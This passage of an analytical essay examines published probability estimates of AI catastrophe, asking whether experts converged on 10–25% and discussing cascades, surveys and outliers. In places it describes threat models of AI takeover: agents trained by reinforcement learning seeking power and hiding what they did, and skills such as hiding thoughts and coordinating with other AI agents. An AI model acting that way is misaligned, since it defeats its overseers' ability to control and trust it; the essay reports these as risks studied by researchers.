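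The source of the upper half of the 10–20% range is also unclear. The TechRadar article that quotes Musk gives Hinton's estimate as 10% within 20 years. Hinton's earliest dated use of 10–20% in the previous section is from June 2024, three months after Musk attributed roughly that range to him. Musk may have heard Hinton use it earlier, or he may have been speaking loosely. Musk's widely reported remark may even have helped stretch Hinton's 10% into 10–20%, but nothing confirms this, and Hinton explained his range at METR without mentioning Musk.

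Musk and Hinton also agree less than they seem to, because Musk was talking about the end of humanity and Hinton was talking about AI taking control. Musk's 2026 statements put the chance of AI taking control far above 20%.

### What happens when people follow one another

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can follow one another into an error even when each has their own evidence. An informational cascade begins when people do best by copying those before them, whatever their own evidence suggests. Suppose that doctors decide in turn whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each doctor has private evidence that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier doctors chose but not their evidence.

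1. Ann decides first, so she follows her own evidence. Suppose it is favourable and she adopts the treatment.
2. Ben can work out from Ann's choice that her evidence was favourable. If his is favourable too, he adopts. If it is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he adopts.
3. Cara knows that Ann's evidence was favourable and that Ben's probably was. Even if her own is unfavourable, she should think the treatment has a 57% chance of being good, so she adopts it.
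4. Dev realises that Cara would have adopted in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was and adopts as well, as does everyone after him.

After four hundred adoptions, an observer knows no more than after the first two. With evidence of this quality, about a quarter of such sequences end with everyone making the wrong choice, which is only slightly better than Ann's 30% chance of error on her own. A hundred doctors who pooled their evidence would almost never be wrong.

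The model fits p(doom) imperfectly. It loses information because the doctors can only adopt or refuse. If they announced exact probabilities, anyone who knew how they reasoned could work out each doctor's evidence, and nobody would need to copy blindly. Percentages should prevent blind copying in the same way, but they do so much less when speakers round to 10% or 20% and don't mention whose opinions they have already included.

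Musk also differs from Cara in that he had been worried for a decade before he cited Hinton, so he may have borrowed only the number. Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on so little evidence that a modest amount of public news can reverse them. Musk and Hinton kept to the same range through two years of rapid progress in AI, which looks more like habit than a cascade.

Even without a cascade, repeated estimates carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose that n people estimate the same quantity, that their errors are equally large on average, and that r is the average correlation between those errors. If σ² is the variance of one person's error, the variance of the group average is:

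σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m fully independent estimates it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent estimates that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent people (5/4.2). Adding more people with equally correlated errors barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent people can't exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

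| Average correlation | Worth of 5 estimates | Worth of 100 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Nobody knows what r is for estimates of AI catastrophe. Measuring it would require comparing many people's forecasts with the outcomes of many such questions, and there are no outcomes yet. It is surely above zero for people who read the same papers and know one another, even if they never copy each other's numbers. The formula also assumes that everyone is estimating the same thing, which Hinton, Musk and Amodei aren't. Still, a journalist who cites all three as evidence for a risk of around 20% is probably giving readers the equivalent of fewer than two independent estimates.

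### Leaders who give a lower figure or none

Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said in October 2025 only that the probability was above zero and big enough to take seriously. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had taken a similar position in February 2024, calling the risk non-zero and worth careful research. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic, though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". (Some reports wrongly credit him with an estimate of 10%.)

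An answer of "above zero" is consistent with both 0.01% and 99%, so it can't count for or against convergence. Without such answers, a chart of estimates from Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Pichai would show complete agreement on 10–25%, but it would include only two of the five, because the other three have given no figure to plot. Adding former company heads would widen the range. Emad Mostaque, the former head of Stability AI, has said 50%, and Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023, has said 5–50%.

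Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave the most direct reason for declining to give an estimate. "It's not zero," she told Fortune in August 2026. "Anything beyond that is just me guessing." She, Altman and Amodei had all signed the 2023 statement that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement included no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% or at 90% could sign it. Hinton also calls his estimate a guess, so he and Ibrahim may disagree more about whether to share a guess publicly than about the risk itself.

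After reporting that Ibrahim wouldn't give an estimate, Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, cited Hinton's 10–20% and Amodei's 25%, so readers still came away with two estimates in the 10–25% band. Ibrahim's disagreement with Musk's predictions, also mentioned in the headline, was over whether money will matter in 2036.

Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a range of 0–10% in July 2025, which overlaps the 10–25% band only at 10%. Journalists quote it far less often than Amodei's 25%, perhaps because Mann is less famous or because a low number is less newsworthy.

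### Do their jobs favour a moderate number?

A company head would have trouble defending a very high or very low estimate. If they said 60%, employees and regulators would ask why the company keeps building AI, while a company that presents itself as unusually careful would lose much of its reason to exist if the figure were 0.1%. An estimate of 10–25% is high enough to justify a large safety effort, but low enough for someone to keep building AI if they believe a less careful competitor would otherwise build it first. Amodei made this kind of argument in his remark about the wrong people being in charge.

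A selection effect could produce moderate estimates from the heads of AI companies even if they all answered honestly. People who think catastrophe is 90% likely mostly don't found AI companies, and people who think the danger is imaginary mostly don't found companies devoted to AI safety. Those who remain will tend to hold views in between, and will have held them before taking the job.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic brought p(doom) to a mass audience, alleged that executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", and wrote that he hears "the same people express fear privately". If so, their private estimates should be higher than their public ones, as one would expect from social conformity. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to hear such conversations, but he named nobody and gave no private numbers.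 His post, which AfroTech reproduces, therefore doesn't show how large any gap is.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. This strengthens the claim, though it also shows a senior researcher saying something frightening in plain words. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The same month, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, a remark that gave CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) its headline. This fits Coxon's account, although lying about risks could mean many things besides shading a percentage.

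Such a gap can arise without commercial pressure. The best-documented one is Hinton's, and he had already left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

Other critics make the opposite charge, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. Tangermann argues in *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He's Creating Could Ravage Human* that AI leaders have a lot to gain from frightening their investors, because the industry can then sell itself as the solution to a problem it helped to create. His example was a 19,000-word essay that Amodei published in January 2026. Fortune (2026) called the same essay as much a marketing message as a prophecy, but didn't accuse Amodei of insincerity. It argued that Anthropic's precautions against catastrophic risks also make its models more reliable, which business customers want.

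The suspicion returned in September 2026, when many people took Hubinger's post for calculated fear marketing. Axios pointed out that Anthropic was weeks away from a stock-market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. But Amodei's behaviour that month doesn't fit the charge very well. If a frightening number helps to sell shares, he had reason to repeat 25% then, but he declined to give any number. A company about to sell shares may also have legal reasons to choose its words carefully, so his silence isn't decisive. His range also dates from 2023, long before the listing. Cal Newport, a critic of the industry, has come to believe from talking to sources connected to the companies that a commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour, and that commercial pressure matters less. He was explaining the companies' conduct rather than their percentages, but his account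 makes it more likely that the fear is sincere.

Company heads' public figures would be too low if they softened their estimates and too high if they used them as marketing. Feeling both pressures could push them towards the middle, but this explanation fits almost any outcome. Altman and Hassabis face similar pressures and have chosen the safest response, which is to give no number.

Anthropic's senior people allow a rough comparison because they share a financial interest in the company's success and access to the same unreleased models. Mann said 0–10%, Amodei said 25% two months later, and Hubinger said over 10% for extinction within ten years alone. The outcomes and dates differ, so the gaps aren't exact. But if common incentives or evidence were strong enough to make the heads of rival companies agree on one figure, they should have had at least as much effect on Mann and Amodei, who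 co-founded the same company.

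## Safety researchers between the extremes

Full-time AI safety researchers more broadly also disagree with one another, as Anthropic's senior people do. They usually explain what their numbers refer to, so their statements are easier to compare than those of company heads. Seven have given dated figures between near-zero and near-certainty, and none can be shown to have moved into the 10–25% band after 2023. Some were already there, some left it or were never in it, and others have never given a figure precise enough to tell.

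### Christiano's numbers in 2023

Paul Christiano's breakdown of April 2023 put him inside the band for most humans dying (20%) and outside it for humanity irreversibly messing up its future (46%), both within ten years of powerful AI. The larger figure has three parts:

- 22% for an AI takeover, of which 15% is for systems that humans build and 7% for later systems that those systems build;
- 9% for most humans dying in other ways, such as more destructive wars or terrorism;
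- 15% for other failures during a period of very fast change, such as a permanent dystopia.

Only the first part is about AI escaping human control. Christiano's estimate of "doom" is 22% if the word covers only that, and 46% if it covers everything. Those figures are 1.1 units apart in log-odds, as wide as the whole 10–25% band. Christiano asked readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that only the 15% was even related to his day job.

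In spring 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) quoted two estimates from a single podcast interview, and its headline used the lower one. The estimates were "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level and a 10–20% chance of a takeover in which many or most humans die.

Even well-informed readers could misread Christiano's estimates. One commenter on his breakdown put the chance of humanity irreversibly damaging its future at 80–90%, and had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. The commenter had overestimated how much the two disagreed because they had the wrong outcome in mind.

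Another commenter reached figures close to Christiano's with a short calculation. He gave a 40% chance that AI would become able to take over before anyone had solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He added a 10% chance of catastrophic misuse and set aside a third of his probability for futures that fit none of his categories. This gave 24% for takeover (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.67) and 31% for doom overall. He noticed the resemblance to Christiano's numbers and guessed that it mostly reflected "the uninformativeness of explicit credences in this domain" (a credence is a degree of belief). Christiano replied that his own credences added little beyond putting numbers on a basic stance. If they are right, two careful people can arrive at 22% and 24% without sharing much evidence.

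### The footnote of September 2026

When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, gives the probability only in a footnote, as 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Axios quoted the warning without the numbers, and the summary that introduces Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, also says only "meaningful risk". News readers could easily conclude that Christiano had stopped giving estimates, as Amodei had.

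The 22% Christiano gave for takeover in 2023 had no calendar deadline, while his new 15% covers only the period to September 2029, so the lower figure doesn't mean his estimate fell. If the risk is 4% in the first year and reaches 15% by the end of the third, it must average about 6% a year in the second and third years. If it stayed at that level, the total over ten years would be about 44%. Christiano doesn't claim this, and he may expect the danger to shrink if the first very capable systems turn out to be controllable. Still, his estimate with no deadline can't be lower than 15%, and it could be well above the 10–25% band.

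Christiano called the new figures "all-things-considered". In 2023 he had used that phrase to mean that his estimates allowed for people's efforts to prevent a disaster, so it isn't evidence that he, like Hinton, had adjusted his figures for other people's opinions.

Christiano's stated reasons concern AI itself. He thought that AI research might be fully automated in anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of that, he thought, the field could make more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He had also long thought it possible that reinforcement learning, which companies use to train AI agents by rewarding success, would lead the agents to seek power and hide what they had done. He wrote that recent incidents suggested this possibility was no longer just theoretical. Publicly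 reported events made him more worried, as the shared-evidence explanation would predict. But those events don't explain why anyone would settle on 10–25%, because he had been giving figures in that range before they happened.

### Rising estimates, into the band and out of it

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reached the band's lower edge too early to support the claim. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one route to catastrophe into six steps, all of which had to happen by 2070. He gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

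1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over $1 trillion (65%).
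5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Moderate changes to a couple of the six numbers are enough to double their product. For example, raising the third to 60% and the fifth to 55% would give 10.6%.

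Carlsmith described the risk again in November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He wrote that AI had a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future, and that spending much of a year on the most promising plan for preventing this had made him more pessimistic. "Double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%, so his estimate may still be within the 10–25% band or may have risen above it.

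Carlsmith also worried that a job at an AI company would change his opinions, because people are "quite epistemically permeable". He had the impression that he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders. If he later gives a lower figure, it will be only weak evidence of social conformity, because his starting point is so vague.

Dan Hendrycks's estimate rose out of the 10–25% band. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk. If Anyone Builds It quotes him as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. That is a rise of at least 2.8 units in log-odds, roughly twice the day-to-day variation Christiano reports in his own answers, so it probably reflects a real change of mind. However, Hendrycks was recalling the 20% figure in 2023 and may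 not have remembered it exactly.

Carlsmith and Hendrycks both became more worried, but whether that moved their estimates into or out of the 10–25% range depended on where they started. Growing concern can raise a low estimate to 10% or a 20% estimate past 25%. Some researchers would consider the range too optimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, estimated a 70% chance of doom in 2023 and thought that people below "say, 20%" were being very unreasonable.

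### Why "above 10%" is not a position in the band

Evan Hubinger's September 2026 statement is probably the most widely read estimate by a safety researcher. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives his wording as ">10% within the next decade". This is a lower bound, so it is consistent with an estimate of 12% or 90%.

The figure is also a lower bound in a second way, because Hubinger was speaking only of everyone dying within the next ten years. It excludes extinction after 2036 and a future in which people survive under the permanent control of AI systems. Manx Radio reports that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence, which might arise as AI systems build smarter versions of themselves. If superintelligence could take longer than ten years to arrive, an estimate with no deadline should be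 higher.

Anyone charting these statements has to choose a number for ">10%", and the obvious choice is 10%. That would put Hubinger at the edge of the band next to Hinton, along with Carlsmith, who said "more than 10%" in 2022. The three would seem to agree, even though Hubinger and Carlsmith gave only lower bounds.

Speakers have good reasons to give a bound instead of an exact figure. A bound commits them only to the part of the claim that matters for the argument, and most listeners already find a 10% chance of everyone dying intolerable. Axios observed that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. If so, we may learn less about a speaker's opinion than we expect, even from an exact "10%".

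### From a range to its middle

Jan Leike, who co-led a large alignment team at OpenAI and later moved to Anthropic, has no point estimate on record. In a 2023 interview, the host guessed that his own p(doom) was more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike answered, "That's probably the range I would give too." This range contains the entire 10–25% band and is four times as wide in log-odds. Since the host named it first, we can't know what Leike would have said unprompted. Such vague answers long predate ChatGPT. When Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked in 2011 about extinction within a year of human-level AI, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

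Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, used to give the same 10–90% range as Leike but now says about 50%. His *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) gives that figure as the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone. As worded, the estimate already allows for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. Irving had explained the number a few weeks earlier, in remarks from the British newspaper Express that were repeated in Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*. He said that some years ago he didn't feel able to be more exact than 10–90%, but later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle.

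The midpoint of 10–90% is 50% in both percentages and log-odds, so Irving's change of number doesn't imply that he changed his mind. If Leike also gave the midpoint of his range, he would say 50% too. Listing one of them at "10–90%" and the other at "50%" makes them look further apart than they may be. Comparing Irving's two answers could also wrongly suggest that he had moved away from the band.

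Irving has substantive reasons for worry. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of the TIME essay, he thinks a superintelligent system would need only four kinds of skill to kill everyone: hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning with other AI agents. He considers these very close to what companies already train for. He has also disagreed with Amodei since 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. Irving expects a sudden change once models surpass the people who supervise them, in a direction that no experiment on weaker models can reveal.

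Part of Irving's distrust comes from a DeepMind project called Sparrow. The team trained a model to answer factual questions without saying anything racist, then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions politely, but it would write racist poems. Amodei has also seen many models misbehave, so the gap between his 25% and Irving's 50% is probably due more to how they interpret such cases than to facts only one of them knows.

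### Takeover is not extinction

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. For what would happen afterwards he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that if AI takes over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and that there is about a 25% chance of literal extinction. Combining the two gives:

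- 35% for a takeover, which is above the band;
- 17.5% for the share of people now alive who would die, in expectation (0.35 × 0.5), which is inside it;
- about 9% for human extinction (0.35 × 0.25), which is below it.

Greenblatt also counts extinctions up to 300 years after a takeover, so the chance of extinction within the decade would be lower than 9%. Although Shlegeris's 35% is the higher figure, it implies a smaller chance than Hubinger's "above 10%" that a takeover will have killed everyone by 2036.

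Shlegeris and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, appear to disagree about how likely AI is to kill humanity. RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) reports that Turner gives a one-in-three chance of this happening within ten years, while Shlegeris gives it less than 9%. RadarOnline is a tabloid, however, and may have reported Turner's view imprecisely.

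| Researcher | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Position relative to 10–25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 22% for takeover, 46% for any irreversible failure (2023) | 15% for loss of control within three years (2026) | Inside at both dates for loss of control, outside in 2023 for the broadest outcome |
| Carlsmith | 5% by 2070 (2021), then above 10% (2022) | "Double-digit" (2025) | Reached or passed the lower edge before 2023 |
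| Hendrycks | About 20% (2021, as recalled in 2023) | Above 80% (2023) | Left |
| Leike | – | 10–90% (2023) | No point estimate |
| Irving | 10–90% (some years earlier) | 50% (2026) | Outside, with no earlier point estimate |
| Shlegeris | – | 35% for takeover within ten years (2026) | Outside for takeover |
| Hubinger | – | Above 10% for extinction within ten years (2026) | Lower bound only |

### Surveys of safety researchers

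The table includes only people who chose to give an estimate and whom others chose to quote. In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander listed the estimates of eight people who took AI risk seriously, in an essay also released as an episode of the SSC Podcast (2023). They ranged from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and 3% for the philosopher William MacAskill to over 90% for Yudkowsky. Only Christiano's estimate, 10–20%, fell entirely within the 10–25% band. Alexander put the estimate of the average person working on alignment at about 30%.

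That last figure may come from a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had a similar result. Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical safety research, and how likely the same loss was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

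Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett published another survey that year, with 75 respondents from AI safety and governance organisations. They asked respondents to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it, including a superintelligent system seizing power, a gradual loss of human influence, war and misuse. The answers therefore aren't estimates of p(doom). Respondents disagreed considerably about which scenarios were likely and had little confidence in their own answers. Two researchers who both told Bensinger 20% could have been worried about quite different events.

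The most recent group figures come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026 the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 people allowed their answers to be published.

| | Bensinger, first question | Bensinger, second question | Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
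| Year | 2021 | 2021 | 2026 |
| Respondents | 44 | 44 | 59 |
| Cause | Too little safety research | AI not doing what its deployers intended | Any |
| Outcome | Future drastically less valuable | Future drastically less valuable | Extinction or permanent disempowerment |
| Deadline | None | None | 2100 |
| Median | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| Mean | 30% | 40% | 34% |

The Summit's median was 25%, the top of the band, but individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The interquartile range was 14–50%, which spans 1.8 units in log-odds, compared with 1.1 for the band. Nine of the 59 respondents said 70% or more. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, so there was some clustering, but that range extends above the band.

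It is hard to tell whether opinion narrowed between 2021 and 2026. In all three columns the mean is about ten points above the median, which suggests a similar tail of very worried people each time, but we can't work out from a mean and a median how wide the middle half of the answers was. The questions also differ. Bensinger's had no deadline and covered a broader outcome, which included a pleasant future that wasted most of its potential. Both differences should make his figures higher.

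The Summit question didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that killed everyone would count. One respondent said that most of their probability came from the later effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Others disagreed about what disempowerment meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. These 59 people's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI must therefore be somewhat lower than the published figures.

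The same respondents agreed more about timing. Asked for the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AI being able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, half gave a year between 2031 and 2036. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly could therefore bring everyone's timelines together without resolving most of the disagreement about catastrophe.

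### The dispute about the Summit's sample

When the organisers published the results, a commenter objected that the event had partly created the consensus it reported. He said the organisers had invited people whose beliefs fitted one cluster of ideas, which he associated with effective altruism and two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. According to him, they then polled the attendees after giving them memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, and presented the results as the view of "leaders and key thinkers". He guessed that the cluster represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

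The organiser who replied agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, and that some attendees had answered after reading the memos. But he thought the effect was smaller than the commenter implied. The organisers had recommended particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked them by attendees' votes instead. He also thought that many people would have considered these questions long before the event, and that many had probably answered before reading the memos, though he did not have the full data. He concluded from the survey that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

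The complaint about the memos was mainly about priorities. Several memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then favoured putting more resources into it. The organiser has the better case on the risk estimates, because the answers show little agreement about p(doom). Half of them were 14% or lower, or 50% or higher. Comparing people who answered before reading the memos with those who answered afterwards would show whether the memos had any effect.

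The objection about invitations is harder to answer. Another commenter named five camps that he thought the first critic's description left out, including academic machine-learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky's institute. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Leaving out Yudkowsky's allies would remove some very high estimates, and leaving out academics would probably remove low ones, so both omissions could make opinion in the field look less divided than it is. A third commenter pointed out that self-described AI ethicists, who mostly worry about harms from present-day systems, were unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Nobody in the published sample gave an answer below 5%.

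## Estimates near certainty and near zero

Some well-known people in computing think the risk is close to zero, which nobody in the Summit's sample does, and others think catastrophe is almost certain. If opinion as a whole had converged on 10–25% after 2023, these people would have had to move the furthest. There is no sign that any of the seven people in the table moved towards that range, although only Yampolskiy has more than one dated figure of his own.

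| Person | Statements | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Over 90% (in Scott Alexander's list, March 2023); above 95% (undated) | AI kills everyone |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.999999% (early 2024); 99.9% (June 2024); 99.99% (cited in September 2026) | Extinction, within 100 years in the June version |
| Connor Leahy | Above 90% (November 2024) | Unspecified |
| Max Tegmark | About 90% (spring 2025) | Loss of control over superintelligence |
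| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01% (2024); "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (2026) | AI wipes us out, in the 2024 version |
| Grady Booch | About 0% (December 2023) | Unspecified |
| Marc Andreessen | 0% (2024) | Unspecified |

### Why the pessimists stay where they are

Roman Yampolskiy believes that nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence. In June 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how likely superintelligence was to destroy civilisation within a hundred years. Yampolskiy compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and said developers would have to write the most complex software ever made, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century. Fridman objected that software that does something unintended is a long way from software that kills billions of people. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*,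 he replied that today's systems already fail, and that they do limited harm only because they can't do very much.

Yampolskiy's argument requires only one fatal bug to turn up eventually. A constant risk of 6.7% a year comes to 99.9% over a century, but only 50% over ten years. If Hubinger's 10% per decade continued for a century, the total risk would be 65%. Yampolskiy's longer time horizon may therefore explain part of the gap between his estimate and those in the 10–25% band.

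The calculation assumes that the danger never falls. It could fall if people learned from controlling weaker systems how to control stronger ones, but Yampolskiy doesn't expect this to work for long. He told Fridman that we may do a good job with "GPT-5, six, seven", but that the systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, and that an attacker needs to find only one weakness. Evidence that current models are safe therefore gives him almost no reason to lower his estimate.

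The exact number of nines in Yampolskiy's estimate means little. TechRadar reported 99.999999% in early 2024, and a few months later Altchek's *Why this AI researcher thinks there's a 99.9% chance* gave 99.9%. In log-odds these are 11.5 units apart, a slightly larger gap than the one between LeCun's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90%. Yampolskiy surely didn't change his mind that much in that time. He also told Fridman that he saw no good long-term outcome from superintelligence, and his bad outcomes included people living "like animals in a zoo", which Musk might not count as doom.

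Musk and Amodei both argue that careful people should build AI before careless ones do. Yampolskiy rejects this because he thinks uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever makes it. He called Musk's 10–20% "a bit too conservative".

By the time TIME profiled him, Yudkowsky had been warning for more than two decades that AI would probably kill everyone, so his position can't be a reaction to ChatGPT. He isn't as certain as people sometimes suggest. An estimate of 95% gives humanity a one in 20 chance of survival, while the 99.999% disavowed on his book's website would give it one in 100,000. The website also includes an objection to single p(doom) figures. *If Anyone Builds It* distinguishes the view that the world can't prevent a catastrophe from the view that it can but won't, and warns that confusing the two could discourage people from trying to prevent one.

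That distinction affects what could move a pessimist into the 10–25% range. As with Amodei's right and wrong paths, much depends on what governments do. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely unless governments halt superintelligence, and gives a halt a 4% chance, has a p(doom) of about 95%. A treaty that raised the chance of a halt to 80% would lower that p(doom) to about 20%.

Leahy, a co-founder of the AI research group EleutherAI, has kept to the same argument, though he has only one dated estimate. In June 2023, he discussed how little anyone understands about what happens inside neural networks on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The interview usually cited for his 90% estimate, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024), has a segment titled "AI is grown, not written". Training produces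 systems that even their makers can't read, and Leahy wants a science of intelligence before anyone builds more powerful ones. In November 2025, on the podcast episode *The AI Doomers* (2025), he and Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares were still calling for a global halt.

PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations* reports that Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, put the "Compton constant" at 90%. *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, a Guardian report from May 2025, defines the constant as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. Tegmark and three of his students named it after Arthur Compton, who said he had approved the first nuclear test after putting the odds of a runaway fusion reaction at slightly less than one in three million. Tegmark wants companies to make the equivalent calculation for AI.

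The Compton constant applies only if someone builds superintelligence, and losing control of it might not cause extinction. Someone who accepted Tegmark's 90% could still give an overall estimate of 10–25% if they doubted that anyone would build superintelligence.

### Why the sceptics stay where they are

In April 2026, LeCun told an audience at Brown that "AI sucks" and that systems which manipulate language fool us into thinking they are smart. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports his view that human-like intelligence will need a different approach. Because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-like intelligence, their rapid progress hasn't alarmed him as it alarmed Hinton and Bengio.

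The limits of language models don't justify an estimate below 0.01%. LeCun is trying to develop an alternative to them, so he presumably gives it a fair chance of working. If he thought there was a 50% chance of human-level machines by some date, he would have to put the chance that they cause a catastrophe below 0.02%. He also argues that a wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so engineers can build machines without it. But safety researchers such as Christiano worry about systems that seek power because it helps them succeed at whatever training rewarded, which wouldn't require an inborn wish to dominate. LeCun's estimate depends much more on whether he is right about this than on the limits of language models.

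LeCun's comparisons have changed, though his opinion may not have. In 2024 he considered AI less likely to wipe us out than an asteroid. Asteroids like the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth perhaps once in 100 million years, so the chance in any century is about one in a million. By 2026 he was comparing AI with nuclear war, which most people consider far more likely than such an asteroid. Taken literally, the new comparison would allow someone who put the risk of nuclear war at 5% to put the risk from AI at 0.5%. But LeCun also called any guess a wild one, as Scribner reported, and he didn't sound more worried. That May he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and said they were harming teenagers' mental health, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026).

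Andreessen, a venture capitalist, rejects the premise altogether. He argued in a 2023 essay that AI is code that people own and control, not a living thing that evolved to fight for survival. Booch, a software engineer, compared the risk to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner and suffocating him. A room of 50 cubic metres contains about 2.6 × 10²⁶ oxygen molecules. Even the chance that all of them are in a given half of the room has log-odds of about −10²⁶, compared with −9.2 for a probability of 0.01%. Booch clearly meant that the catastrophe won't happen, and his comparison can't usefully be plotted with the other estimates.

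### Movement that percentages hide

People with estimates near 0% or 100% would seem hardly to change their minds even if they responded to evidence like everyone else. If a discovery multiplied everyone's odds by ten, a person at 20% would go to 71%, while a person at 0.01% would go to only 0.1%. A reassuring discovery that divided everyone's odds by ten would take a person at 99.9% only to 99.0%.

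LeCun and Yampolskiy could therefore have changed their minds substantially since 2024 without anyone noticing. Either would need overwhelming evidence to enter the 10–25% band. Someone at 0.01% would have to multiply their odds by about 1,100 to reach 10%, and someone at 99.9% would have to divide theirs by about 3,000 to reach 25%.

### Listening only to people nearby

Social influence could also leave the ends fixed while the middle comes together, if people listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. Researchers call this bounded confidence. In *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (2002), Hegselmann and Krause represented each person's opinion as a number. In every round, each person replaces their number with the average of all the numbers within a set distance of it, including their own:

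new view of person i = average of all views x with |x − xᵢ| ≤ ε

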